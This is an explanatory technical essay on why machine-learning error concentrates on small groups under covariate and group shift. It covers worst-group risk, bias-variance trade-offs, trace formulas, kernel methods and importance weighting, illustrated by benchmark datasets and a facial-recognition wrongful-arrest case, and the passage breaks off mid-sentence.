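# Why accuracy on minority groups depends on estimator variance: robust generalisation under covariate shift and group imbalance

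## Covariate shift, group imbalance and the error of the worst-off group

A machine learning model generalises if it stays accurate on data that played no part in its training. Robust generalisation also requires it to stay accurate when the people it is used on differ from those in its training data, and on groups that made up only a small part of that data. Average accuracy can hide a failure to meet this standard. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to tell from a photograph whether a celebrity's hair is blond or dark. On new photographs the network was right 94.8% of the time overall, but only 41.1% of the time in the worst of four groups defined by hair colour and gender. Blond men were the rare group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. Almost all the men in data like these have dark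 hair, so a network that relies on gender to predict hair colour misclassifies blond men even though it is right about dark-haired men.

### Who pays for the gap

Mistakes do more harm in policing than in classifying hair colour. British police search some 19 million custody photographs with a face-matching program from the German company Cognitec. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, describe the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of south Asian heritage. The program matched him to footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles from his home that he had never visited, and police held him for nearly 10 hours. Thames Valley Police conceded to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denies that the arrest was unlawful and says officers based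 it on their own comparison of the two faces.

The program errs far more often on some groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was false. At a match threshold of 0.8, the program returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, rising to 9.9% for Black women. The test database held about 30,000 images for each combination of gender and ethnicity, so an unbalanced database cannot explain the difference. At a threshold of 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the program found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, police chiefs raised the threshold after the test and lowered it again in November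 2024, when officers complained of lost matches. The article also reports that a 2026 inspection could not establish with certainty whether the program's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Unequal error rates can have several causes, so this case is evidence of the harm but does not show that a small training sample caused it.

Repeated retraining can also widen an accuracy gap between groups. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, simulated a service where users quit in proportion to the errors they encounter and the operator retrains the model each round on the remaining users. Two groups started with 1,000 users each and similar, high accuracy. Chance made one group slightly smaller, so the next model fitted the larger group a little better, and more of the smaller group quit. After 500 rounds, almost none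 of the smaller group remained in the data.

Why not fit a separate model for each group? In the United States the law often stands in the way. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that the usual reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules out different predictive models for different groups of borrowers, and that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages them in hiring. In 1991 Congress went further and forbade employers to adjust test scores, or to use different cutoffs, by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. For lenders the detailed rule is the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B. With narrow exceptions, it bars a creditor from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction.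 (Age is partly exempt: a statistically sound scoring system may use it, provided that it does not count against the elderly.)

A 2026 amendment, in effect since July 21, also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its results, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The regulation now prevents a lender from fitting a separate model for each race, but does not treat a higher error rate for one race as a violation in itself. A lender who wants to narrow the gap in error rates therefore has to change how the single shared model is fitted.

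### Three ways the population can change

A model predicts an outcome $y$ from inputs $x$. The training distribution $P$ describes the population that supplies the training examples, and the test distribution $Q$ describes the population on which people use the model. Each distribution combines how common each input is, $P(x)$ or $Q(x)$, with how the outcome depends on the input, $P(y \mid x)$ or $Q(y \mid x)$.

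Suppose a hospital fits a model to predict stroke risk from age and blood pressure. Of the patients in its records, 95% are men, most of them between 45 and 60.

- **Covariate shift.** A clinic in a retirement town adopts the model. Its patients are mostly over 75, but a patient of a given age and blood pressure runs the same risk in both places. The inputs have a new distribution, $Q(x) \neq P(x)$, while $Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$.
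- **Group shift.** A second clinic has as many women as men. Its women resemble the few women in the hospital's records in age, blood pressure and strokes alike, and its men resemble the men. If $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$, the population has gone from $\sum_g p_g P_g$ to $\sum_g q_g P_g$: only the shares are new.
- **A change in the input-outcome relation.** A third clinic gives its patients a new drug that prevents strokes. The same age and blood pressure now go with a lower risk, so $Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x)$, and the old records are misleading however many of them there are.

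Group shift and covariate shift can overlap. Suppose that at a given age and blood pressure the risk is 10% for men and 6% for women, and that the model has no input for sex. If 95% of these patients are men, the pooled risk is 9.8%; if half are men, it is 8%. The group shift changes the relation between the inputs and the outcome, even though nothing changes within either group. A group shift is a pure covariate shift only if the groups share the same $P(y \mid x)$ or the inputs reveal the group.

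Whether it is fair to assume a fixed relation between $x$ and the outcome depends on how the outcome is produced. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) consider the assumption reasonable when human annotators label $x$ by looking at it, but doubtful when predicting whether an offender will reoffend, because unrecorded factors such as income or location affect the outcome and differ between races.

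### Average risk, worst-group risk and robust risk

A loss $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ is a number for how badly a model $\theta$ does on one example: the squared error, say, or 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A risk is an expected loss. The average risk is the expected loss over the training distribution,

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))].$$

Nobody can compute it, since nobody has the whole population. The standard substitute is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the model with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

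$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

A group with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight in this sum. The worst-group risk, $\max_g R_g(\theta)$, is instead the largest of the risks $R_g(\theta)$ within each group, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group. Hashimoto and colleagues connect this criterion to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, applies the criterion in training by minimising the training loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

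Both quantities belong to a larger family. Write $R_Q(\theta)$ for the expected loss on examples drawn from a test distribution $Q$. Choose a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of test distributions that might occur, and define the robust risk as the expected loss under the worst of them:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} R_Q(\theta).$$

(The supremum is a maximum that also covers cases where the worst value is approached but never reached.) If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only $P$, the robust risk is the average risk. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every possible mixture of the groups, the robust risk is the worst-group risk. A mixture gives each group a share $q_g \geq 0$, and the shares add up to 1, so the expected loss under the mixture, $\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$, is a weighted average of the group risks. This average cannot exceed the largest group risk, and it equals the largest when the worst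 group has a share of 1. For example, if two groups have risks of 0.05 and 0.60, a population with 90% in the first group and 10% in the second has an average risk of 0.105. Other splits give average risks from 0.05 to 0.60, with the highest when everyone is in the second group.

Without group labels, the set must be defined another way. Duchi and colleagues include every subpopulation, defined by its inputs, that makes up at least a share $\alpha_0$ of the whole. With $\alpha_0 = 0.1$, the robust risk is in effect the average loss over the tenth of inputs on which the model does worst. Hashimoto and colleagues instead include every distribution whose chi-squared divergence from $P$, a measure of how unevenly it reweights $P$, is at most a chosen radius. A radius of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ is enough to cover any group with share $\alpha$, which is 81 for a tenth of the population and 9,801 for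 a hundredth. A ball this large also contains many distributions that never occur in practice, and a model trained to do well on all of them can be needlessly pessimistic. Sagawa and colleagues give this as their reason for using a fixed list of groups.

### Bias and variance in a small regression

An estimator is a rule that turns a training set into a fitted model. ERM is one. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by one point per unit of dose, give or take individual variation with a variance of 4, so that

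$$y = w^* x + \varepsilon, \qquad w^* = 1, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon) = 4.$$

A doctor who does not know $w^*$ gives one unit to each of four patients and fits a line through the origin by least squares. Her fitted slope $\hat w$ is the average of the four responses.

The difference between $\hat w$ and $w^*$ is the estimation error: the gap between the fitted model and the best model of the same kind for the chosen objective. Four other patients would have given her a different slope. Over many such samples the slopes average out at 1, the right answer, so this estimator has no bias. They scatter around 1 with a variance of $4/4 = 1$, and this scatter is the estimator variance. For a new patient who takes dose $x$, the expected squared error is

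$$\mathbb{E}\,[(y - \hat w x)^2] = \underbrace{4}_{\text{noise}} + x^2\Big[\underbrace{(\mathbb{E}\,\hat w - w^*)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\hat w)}_{\text{variance}}\Big].$$

The first term is irreducible noise. Even a doctor who knew $w^*$ exactly would face it. At a dose of one unit the total is $4 + 0 + 1 = 5$. (Bias in this sense is a property of an estimator and has nothing to do with prejudice, although a biased estimator may well treat a group badly.)

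If the doctor adds a ridge penalty, which penalises large slopes, she minimises $\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 + \lambda w^2$. With $\lambda = 4$ the fitted slope is half the average response. Its mean is 0.5 instead of 1, which gives a squared bias of 0.25. Halving the estimate also divides its variance by four, from 1 to 0.25, so her expected error drops from 5 to 4.5. A ridge penalty is one form of regularisation, the general name for any choice that keeps a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could. Early stopping, which ends training before the fit is perfect, is another.

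The doctor could also go to the opposite extreme and use a more flexible model. If the four patients had taken four different doses, a cubic curve, which has four coefficients, could have passed through all four points exactly, noise included. Fitting the training data exactly is called interpolation, and a model with enough free parameters to do it is overparameterised. If the model has parameters to spare, many different curves fit the data perfectly, and something other than the data must determine which one is chosen. Modern neural networks are usually in this position. The hair-colour network was right on 99.9% of its training photographs even in its worst group, so its errors on new photographs did not come from a failure to fit the training photographs.

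Some of a group's error comes from the training objective and from sharing a model with other groups, rather than from estimation. Suppose the drug lowers blood pressure by one point per unit in men and by two in women, with equal noise, and that everyone takes one unit and the model must use the same slope for both sexes. If 90% of patients are men, the slope with the lowest average risk is 1.1, which adds 0.81 to the squared error for women. Unlimited data would not reduce that figure. Minimising the worst-group risk instead gives a slope of 1.5, which adds 0.25 for each sex. Regularisation does not fix this kind of gap.

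### Three benchmark datasets

Much of the experimental evidence comes from three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues put into a common form. Each has a label and a spurious feature, which is an input feature that predicts the label in most of the training data but not in every group. A group is one combination of label and spurious feature value. The researchers know every training example's group, but the model does not receive it at test time.

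Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another, with waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. CelebA is the set of celebrity faces from the opening example. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers often used words such as "never" and "nothing" when writing the contradictions, so a model can score well by spotting those words.

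| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 1.2% |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation word or none | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailed, with negation) | 0.7% |

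Although the two groups make up similar shares of their datasets, CelebA has about 25 times as many blond men as Waterbirds has waterbirds on land. That difference affects how precisely anything can be estimated from each group.

### The argument in four premises

There is a simple argument that regularisation should help minority groups, meaning groups with a small share of the training data, whether or not they are social minorities. The argument concerns only the part of their error that comes from estimation. Fallah and colleagues show that, for linear models, this part can differ greatly between two groups that share a model. If the following four premises all hold in a given setting, choices that lower variance, including regularisation, will raise worst-group accuracy there.

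1. **The robust risk magnifies estimation error.** A mistake in the fitted model may cost little on average over the training population and a great deal at inputs that are rare in training and common in use. If the doctor's slope is off by 0.5, a patient on one unit of the drug suffers a squared error of 0.25 from it, and a patient on three units suffers 2.25.

2. **Small groups leave what matters to them poorly estimated.** The features that separate a waterbird from a landbird when the background is misleading have to come largely from the few examples where it is misleading, and Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land.

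3. **Much of the resulting error is variance.** Imagine training the hair-colour network many times on fresh samples of photographs. If each network failed on different blond men, the error would be mostly variance. If they all failed on the same ones, it would be mostly bias, and steadier estimates would only make the mistake more dependable.

4. **Regularisation removes more variance than it adds bias.** This was true for the doctor, whose penalty removed 0.75 of variance and added 0.25 of squared bias. But had the drug's true effect been three points per unit, the same penalty would have added 2.25 of squared bias, and she would have done better without it.

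## How a change in the inputs magnifies estimation error

The first premise is that a mistake in the fitted model can add little prediction error on the training population but a lot on another. For a linear model, a few lines of algebra give the exact increase for each group.

### The trace formula

Suppose the outcome depends on $d$ inputs in the same way in every group:

$$y = x^\top w^* + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid x] = 0, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon \mid x) = \sigma^2.$$

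The vector $w^*$ contains the true coefficients, and $x^\top w^*$ is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient. Training produces an estimate $\hat w$ with error $e = \hat w - w^*$. A group's excess risk is its expected loss minus that of the best model, which here is $w^*$ with a loss of $\sigma^2$.

1. Take a new person from group $g$. The prediction error is $y - x^\top \hat w = \varepsilon - x^\top e$. Square it and average over the noise. The cross term vanishes because the noise averages zero at every $x$, which leaves $\sigma^2 + (x^\top e)^2$.
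2. Average over the people in the group while holding the fitted model fixed. Since $(x^\top e)^2 = e^\top x x^\top e$, the excess risk is $e^\top \Sigma_g\, e$, where $\Sigma_g = \mathbb{E}_g[x x^\top]$ is the group's second-moment matrix. Its diagonal holds the average square of each input, and the other entries hold the average products of pairs of inputs.
3. Average over training sets. The number $e^\top \Sigma_g\, e$ equals $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_g\, e e^\top)$, where the trace $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Therefore

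$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{excess risk of group } g] = \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_g M), \qquad M = \mathbb{E}\,[e e^\top].$$

The matrix $M$ describes the estimator's mean squared error, which includes both squared bias and variance. $M$ is the same for every group because all groups share the fitted model. With a single input, the formula reduces to the one in the doctor example, which is the squared dose times the sum of squared bias and variance.

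Least squares has no bias when the linear model is correct. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the training inputs, then $e = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top \varepsilon$, and for those inputs $M = \sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$. With many more examples than coefficients, $X^\top X$ is close to $n\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the whole training population. That gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{excess risk of group } g] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_g \Sigma^{-1}).$$

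If the average product of every two different inputs is zero, the trace is a sum of ratios, one per input: the input's average square in the group divided by its average square in training. An input that is usually zero in training and usually large in the group has a high ratio. (The approximation is optimistic when data are scarce. With 10 examples, 5 coefficients and Gaussian inputs centred on zero, the exact average excess risk is $1.25\,\sigma^2$, and the approximation gives $0.5\,\sigma^2$.)

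The trace averages to $d$ over the training population, so the average excess risk is about $\sigma^2 d/n$ for any input distribution. The input distribution determines only how that risk is split across the groups.

### Ten people in a thousand

In a simple example, a training set has 1,000 people, a noise variance of 1 and two features. The first feature is 1 for everyone. The second is 0 for the 990 people in the majority, $+1$ for five of the 10 people in the minority and $-1$ for the other five. The products of the two features sum to zero over the training set, so the features are orthogonal.

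The first coefficient draws on 1,000 examples and has a variance of $1/1000 = 0.001$. The second draws on 10 and has a variance of $1/10 = 0.1$. A prediction for someone in the majority uses only the first coefficient, so the majority's excess risk is 0.001. A prediction for someone in the minority uses both, for an excess risk of 0.101. The average is

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.101 = 0.002,$$

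which is $\sigma^2 d / n$, as it should be. Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that 1,000 examples were plenty for two coefficients. Yet the minority's excess risk is 101 times the majority's, and this 1% of the population accounts for about half of the total. If the model moves to a population in which half the people belong to the minority, the average excess risk rises from 0.002 to 0.051, although no coefficient has changed.

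The relative difference between the groups is smaller when label noise is included. The minority's total expected squared error is 1.101 and the majority's is 1.001, a difference of about 10%. The gap widens with the number of features that only the minority has. With five of them, all orthogonal and on the same scale, the minority's excess risk would be 0.501. The gap is also proportional to $\sigma^2$. If the labels had no noise, least squares would recover both coefficients exactly from these 1,000 examples, so there would be no estimation error to magnify.

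A rare combination of features can magnify the error even when each feature is common. Suppose two features each take the values $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, and that they agree in 950 of the 1,000 examples. When they agree, the prediction depends on the sum of the two coefficients, which is estimated from 950 examples. When they disagree, it depends on the difference, which is estimated from only 50. The excess risks are $1/950 \approx 0.001$ and $1/50 = 0.02$, even though neither feature on its own is rarer in one group than in the other. Waterbirds has a similar structure, since bird and background usually agree. This similarity is a reason to expect higher error on the rare combinations in Waterbirds, but it doesn't prove that variance is the cause, because a neural network is not a linear regression.

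### Group size and group difference

The formula does not support the conclusion that small groups have higher error because they are small. The table below keeps the minority at 10 people in 1,000 and varies only who has the second feature.

| Who has the second feature | Average excess risk | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the minority | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| Everyone | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
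| Only the majority | 0.002 | 0.00201 | 0.001 |

When everyone has the feature, the minority benefits fully from the majority's data, and the model is equally accurate for both groups. When only the majority has it, the model is more accurate for the minority, because predictions for the minority never use the less certain coefficient.

Fallah and colleagues prove a version of this for two groups that may also differ in their true coefficients. A planner chooses how much weight to put on each group's risk and aims for the shared linear model that minimises the weighted risk. If the planner knows both groups' second-moment matrices (which the paper calls covariance matrices), the best estimator is unbiased for this target, and its error again raises group $g$'s expected risk by $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_g M)$. Sample sizes and noise levels affect this increase only through $M$, which is the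 same for both groups. If the two second-moment matrices are equal, estimation error therefore raises both groups' expected risk by the same amount, even when one group supplied far more data.

Their simulations are consistent with this. With 15 inputs and 30 examples from each group, they gave one group's inputs a standard deviation of 1 and the other's 2.5. When the planner knows the covariances, the formula predicts an expected increase $2.5^2 = 6.25$ times as large for the group with the more spread-out inputs. Over 100 repetitions, that group did have the larger average increase. When they gave the groups equal covariances but unequal samples of 50 and 30, the increases were roughly equal. This imbalance is mild compared with 990 and 10, but the result follows from the algebra.

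A group's size therefore does not by itself determine how much it is harmed. Size matters when a group differs from the rest, because its own few examples are then the main source of information about that difference. The group's excess risk is also bounded. A group with share $p_g$ of the training data contributes at least $p_g \Sigma_g$ to $\Sigma$, so $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_g\Sigma^{-1})$ is at most $d/p_g$, and its excess risk is at most about $\sigma^2 d/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of its examples. A separate regression on the group's own data would give roughly the same value. In the example, a separate regression would give the 10 people an excess risk of $2/10 = 0.2$. Sharing a model with the majority roughly halves this, because the majority supplies nearly all the information about the first coefficient. Pooling the data therefore helps even the group with the largest error,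 provided the linear model is correct for everyone.

### One training set, one winner

These are averages over many training sets, but a lender or a hospital has only one. When the groups' true coefficients differ, the result from one training set can differ quite a bit from the average.

In the drug example, the slope is 1 in men and 2 in women. If both sexes count equally, the best shared slope is 1.5, which adds 0.25 to each sex's squared error. If chance instead produces a fitted slope of 1.6, the women's added error falls to $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the men's rises to $0.6^2 = 0.36$. A slope of 1.4 would reverse the two figures. If slopes of 1.4 and 1.6 are equally likely, each sex's added error averages 0.26, so estimation error raises the expected squared error by 0.01 for both. In any one draw, however, one sex's error falls by 0.09 and the other's rises by 0.11.

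The general identity behind this is

$$R_g(\hat w) - R_g(w_\lambda) = (\hat w - w_\lambda)^\top \Sigma_g (\hat w - w_\lambda) + 2\,(\hat w - w_\lambda)^\top \Sigma_g (w_\lambda - w_g),$$

where $w_\lambda$ is the best shared model for the chosen weights and $w_g$ is the best model for group $g$. The first term is never negative and shrinks like $1/n$. The second can have either sign and shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, so in large samples it decides who gains. Weighted by the planner's weights, the second terms of the two groups cancel, which means that the groups cannot both gain. Fallah and colleagues prove that, if each group's inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable and the true coefficients differ, each group comes out ahead of the ideal model with a probability of nearly one half once both samples are large. Since both cannot win at once, almost every training set then has one winner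 and one loser. An auditor who finds that a deployed model treats a group worse than intended may be looking at the luck of a single draw, and one who finds no such harm may be too.

If the planner also has to estimate the covariances, errors in those estimates shift the compromise it chooses between the two groups, because the best compromise depends on how their inputs are spread. This adds a bias term that grows with the squared distance between the groups' true coefficients. It also leaves a signed term that no longer averages to zero and moves risk from one group to the other. Both terms disappear when the groups have the same coefficients. The trace formula therefore gives the full expected harm under covariate shift with a correct linear model, but only part of it when the groups differ in how inputs relate to outcomes.

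The same pattern extends to logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, and to related models. The group's second-moment matrix is replaced by one that weights each person by $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the predicted probability of a yes. This weight is largest when $\pi$ is near one half, so estimation error can affect two groups with identical covariance matrices differently if one has more borderline cases. The result describes the leading terms as both groups' samples grow in proportion while the number of inputs stays fixed, so it is less reliable for a group with 56 examples.

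### Can a better estimator avoid the magnification?

Least squares ignores the test population, so a method that used information about that population might do better. Statisticians study such questions by finding each estimator's worst-case error over a stated set of problems. The smallest of these worst-case errors is called the minimax risk, and no method can guarantee a lower error over the whole set.

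When the model is correct, knowing the destination turns out to be of little use. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training outcomes most probable. For linear regression with Gaussian noise it is the same as least squares. They prove that, with enough data, its excess risk on the test population is at most of order

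$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\, \mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n},$$

up to a logarithmic factor, and that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant. The matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information in training and in use. They measure how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from the truth. In linear regression with unit noise they are simply the second-moment matrices, so this is the trace formula again. The inverse of $\mathcal{I}_S$ captures how uncertain the estimate is, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ captures what that uncertainty costs in the new population. Nothing in the expression depends on the training method, so the magnification belongs to the problem and is not a defect of least squares.

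Two of their examples show how large this effect can be. In the first, the $d$ inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance 1 in training. In use, the mean shifts by a vector $\alpha$ and the variance becomes $v$, so the trace is $\|\alpha\|^2 + v d$. With 10 inputs, an unchanged variance and a shift of length 10, the trace rises from 10 to 110, which makes the achievable excess risk eleven times as large.

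The second example is a logistic regression in which the inputs shift by a distance $r$ in a direction that has no effect on the outcome. The trace still grows, roughly like $d + r^2$, because noise leaves a small coefficient on that direction in the maximum likelihood estimate, and a large shift multiplies it. This is similar to the concern about spurious features, where a model can learn almost correctly that a feature is irrelevant and still make large errors when that feature takes unusual values.

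These guarantees need a lot of data. In the logistic example, the theorem applies only once $n$ exceeds a multiple of $d^4(1+r^6)$, an expression that is about ten billion for 10 inputs and a shift of 10, though Ge and colleagues say their threshold may be much higher than necessary. They also argue that assuming a correct model is realistic because models are now so large and expressive. But the proofs also require a single best-fitting set of parameters, which a model does not have if it is large enough to fit its training data in many ways.

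When data are scarce relative to the number of inputs, the best method is no longer plain least squares. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, treat linear regression with any number of inputs, on the assumption that the true coefficients are not too large and that the second-moment matrices in training ($S$) and in use ($T$) are known. Unlabelled data can often supply both. The best estimator takes the least-squares answer and multiplies it by a matrix $A$. If the true coefficient vector has length at most 1, the optimal $A$ minimises

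$$\underbrace{\big\|(I-A)^\top T (I-A)\big\|}_{\text{worst-case squared bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{c}{n}\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(T A S^{-1} A^\top\big)}_{\text{variance}},$$

where $c$ depends on the noise and on the training inputs. Setting $A$ to the identity matrix $I$ gives back least squares, with no bias and the full variance of the trace formula. A smaller $A$ shrinks the estimate, as the doctor's ridge penalty did. Up to constants, this is the best that any method can do. So shrinkage belongs in the optimal estimator, and the right amount depends on both populations, since $S$ and $T$ both appear in the formula.

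Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts the coefficients a little after each example or small batch. In the same analysis of the linear setting, Liu and colleagues show that it first learns the directions in which the training inputs vary most and leaves the coefficients in the other directions close to their starting value of zero. The error in those other directions is mostly bias, so the argument about variance applies less to them.

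This can also make error on a new population fall abruptly as the training set grows. Suppose the variance of the training inputs falls off across directions as $1, 1/4, 1/9$ and so on, and that predictions on the test population depend equally on the first $d_0$ directions. The guaranteed error then hardly improves until the number of training examples $n$ reaches about $d_0^3$, after which it drops quickly, even though average accuracy can improve steadily throughout. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the drop starts at about 1,000 examples for 10 directions and 8,000 for 20.

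### Flexible models and the density ratio

A linear model can use what it learned in one region to predict in another. A flexible model learns about each region mostly from nearby examples, so its estimation error on a new population depends on how many training examples fall in that population's region. The density ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ measures how scarce these examples are. It is the number of times more common an input $x$ is in use than in training. Let $B$ be its largest value.

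Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, work out what a bounded ratio costs. Their estimator is kernel ridge regression, which fits a curve $f$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \|f\|^2,$$

where the norm $\|f\|$ is large for rough, irregular curves. If the true curve is a combination of $D$ basic shapes, the error on the test population is of order $\sigma^2 B D/n$, up to a logarithm, for a well-chosen $\lambda$. For richer families with infinitely many shapes the error falls more slowly, but it still depends on $B$ and $n$ through $B/n$. In the worst case no estimator can do better, apart from constants and logarithms. A shift with ratio $B$ therefore has the same effect as dividing the sample size by $B$. Remarkably, the method reaches this limit without reweighting the data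 and needs to know nothing about the shift beyond $B$.

For a population that contains only one group, $B$ is at most $1/p_g$, because every input in the group is at least $p_g$ times as frequent in the training population as in the group. The effective sample size $n/B$ is then at least $n p_g$, the number of examples from the group. In the 10-in-1,000 example, $B = 100$ and $D = 2$, so $\sigma^2 BD/n$ is 0.2, about twice the true excess risk of 0.101. The worst-case figure is higher because it assumes the model learns both coefficients from the group's 10 examples, when it learns one of them from the majority.

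A large shift can also reduce the best penalty, although the optimal estimator still uses one. In the richer families, Ma and colleagues find that the best $\lambda$ falls as $B$ grows. For one common type of kernel, it is inversely proportional to the cube root of $B$, so at $B = 100$ it is less than a quarter of its value without a shift. When $D$ is finite, the penalty they recommend does not depend on $B$. A penalty pulls the fitted curve away from the data, and its effect is strongest where data are sparse. An analyst who tunes $\lambda$ for average accuracy will therefore over-smooth the region that the new population occupies.

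The form of regularisation matters too. Instead of adding a penalty, one can minimise the training error among all curves whose norm is at most some limit. This works equally well without a shift but can fail badly with one, even if the true curve respects the limit. Ma and colleagues construct problems in which $B$ grows like $n^{2/3}$ and the error of the capped method never falls below a fixed level, while the error of kernel ridge regression shrinks like $n^{-2/9}$. The capped method keeps the norm within the limit by fitting the curve less closely where the training data are thin. Kernel ridge regression avoids this because the norm of its fitted curve can rise well above that of the true curve. These problems are constructed worst cases, so they prove that the failure can happen but don't show how often it does.

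*Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) extends the optimality result for a bounded ratio, again without weights, to a family of regularised estimators that includes kernel ridge regression. If the test population contains inputs that never occur in training, however, the ratio has no upper limit and these guarantees no longer hold. For that case, Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, match each training input with nearby test inputs. They then bound the test error using the training error, the distance between the matched inputs and the difference between their outcomes, scaled by how sharply the model's predictions and the loss can change. This bounds the error of a given model, and a much better model may exist.

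### When the model is wrong

Everything that favours unweighted training assumes that the model can represent the truth. Suppose instead that the doctor's drug lowers blood pressure by the square of the dose, one point at one unit and nine points at three units, and that she still fits a straight line through the origin. In her records 99% of patients took one unit and 1% took three. With unlimited data her slope settles at

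$$\frac{0.99 \times 1 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 3 \times 9}{0.99 \times 1^2 + 0.01 \times 3^2} = \frac{1.26}{1.08} \approx 1.17.$$

For patients on three units, she predicts a drop of 3.5 points when the true drop is 9. A slope of 3 would be exactly right for them, and her records contain the evidence for it, but the other 99% of the data mostly determine the least-squares fit. More data drawn in the same way will not correct the error.

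Ge and colleagues prove that unweighted maximum likelihood can fail in this way. In some cases it settles on the wrong parameters however large the sample, while a version that weights each example by its density ratio converges to the right ones. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) cites a proof that unweighted kernel ridge regression, a more flexible method, also need not converge to the best available approximation of the true curve. When the model is correct, however, Ge and colleagues' guarantee for weighted maximum likelihood is never better than their guarantee for the unweighted version and is usually worse. It also requires a bounded density ratio, which the unweighted guarantee does not. An analyst who is unsure whether the model is correct therefore has to choose between the unweighted version, which risks a bias that more data will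 not remove, and the weighted version, which usually has higher variance but improves with more data.

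## Small groups, importance weights and how to divide a data budget

The second premise is that a small group's few examples give poor estimates of how it differs from other groups. The standard remedy is importance weighting, which counts those examples more heavily in training. This can change the trade-off between groups in a shared model, but it adds no information about the small group and raises the variance of all the model's estimates.

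### What the weights correct

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by $r = Q(x,y)/P(x,y)$, the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training. Under covariate shift this is the density ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$, and under group shift it is the ratio of the group's shares, $q_g/p_g$. The weighted loss then has the right expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\,r\,\ell\,] = \int P\,\frac{Q}{P}\,\ell = \int Q\,\ell = \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\,\ell\,].$$

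The only requirement is that everything that can occur in use can also occur in training. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, credit Hidetoshi Shimodaira with showing in 2000 that, under certain conditions, a model fitted with these weights has no bias in the limit of large samples.

The doctor fitted a straight line to a drug whose effect is the square of the dose. With 1% of her patients on three units and the rest on one, her slope was 1.17. To make predictions for a population in which half the patients take three units, she gives each three-unit patient a weight of $0.5/0.01 = 50$ and each one-unit patient a weight of $0.5/0.99 \approx 0.505$. With unlimited data, her slope becomes 2.8, the best slope for that population.

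### Effective sample size

With limited data, the weights make the fit depend heavily on a few people. The simplest case is a weighted average of $n$ outcomes, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Its variance is $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 / (\sum_i w_i)^2$, the same as that of an ordinary average of

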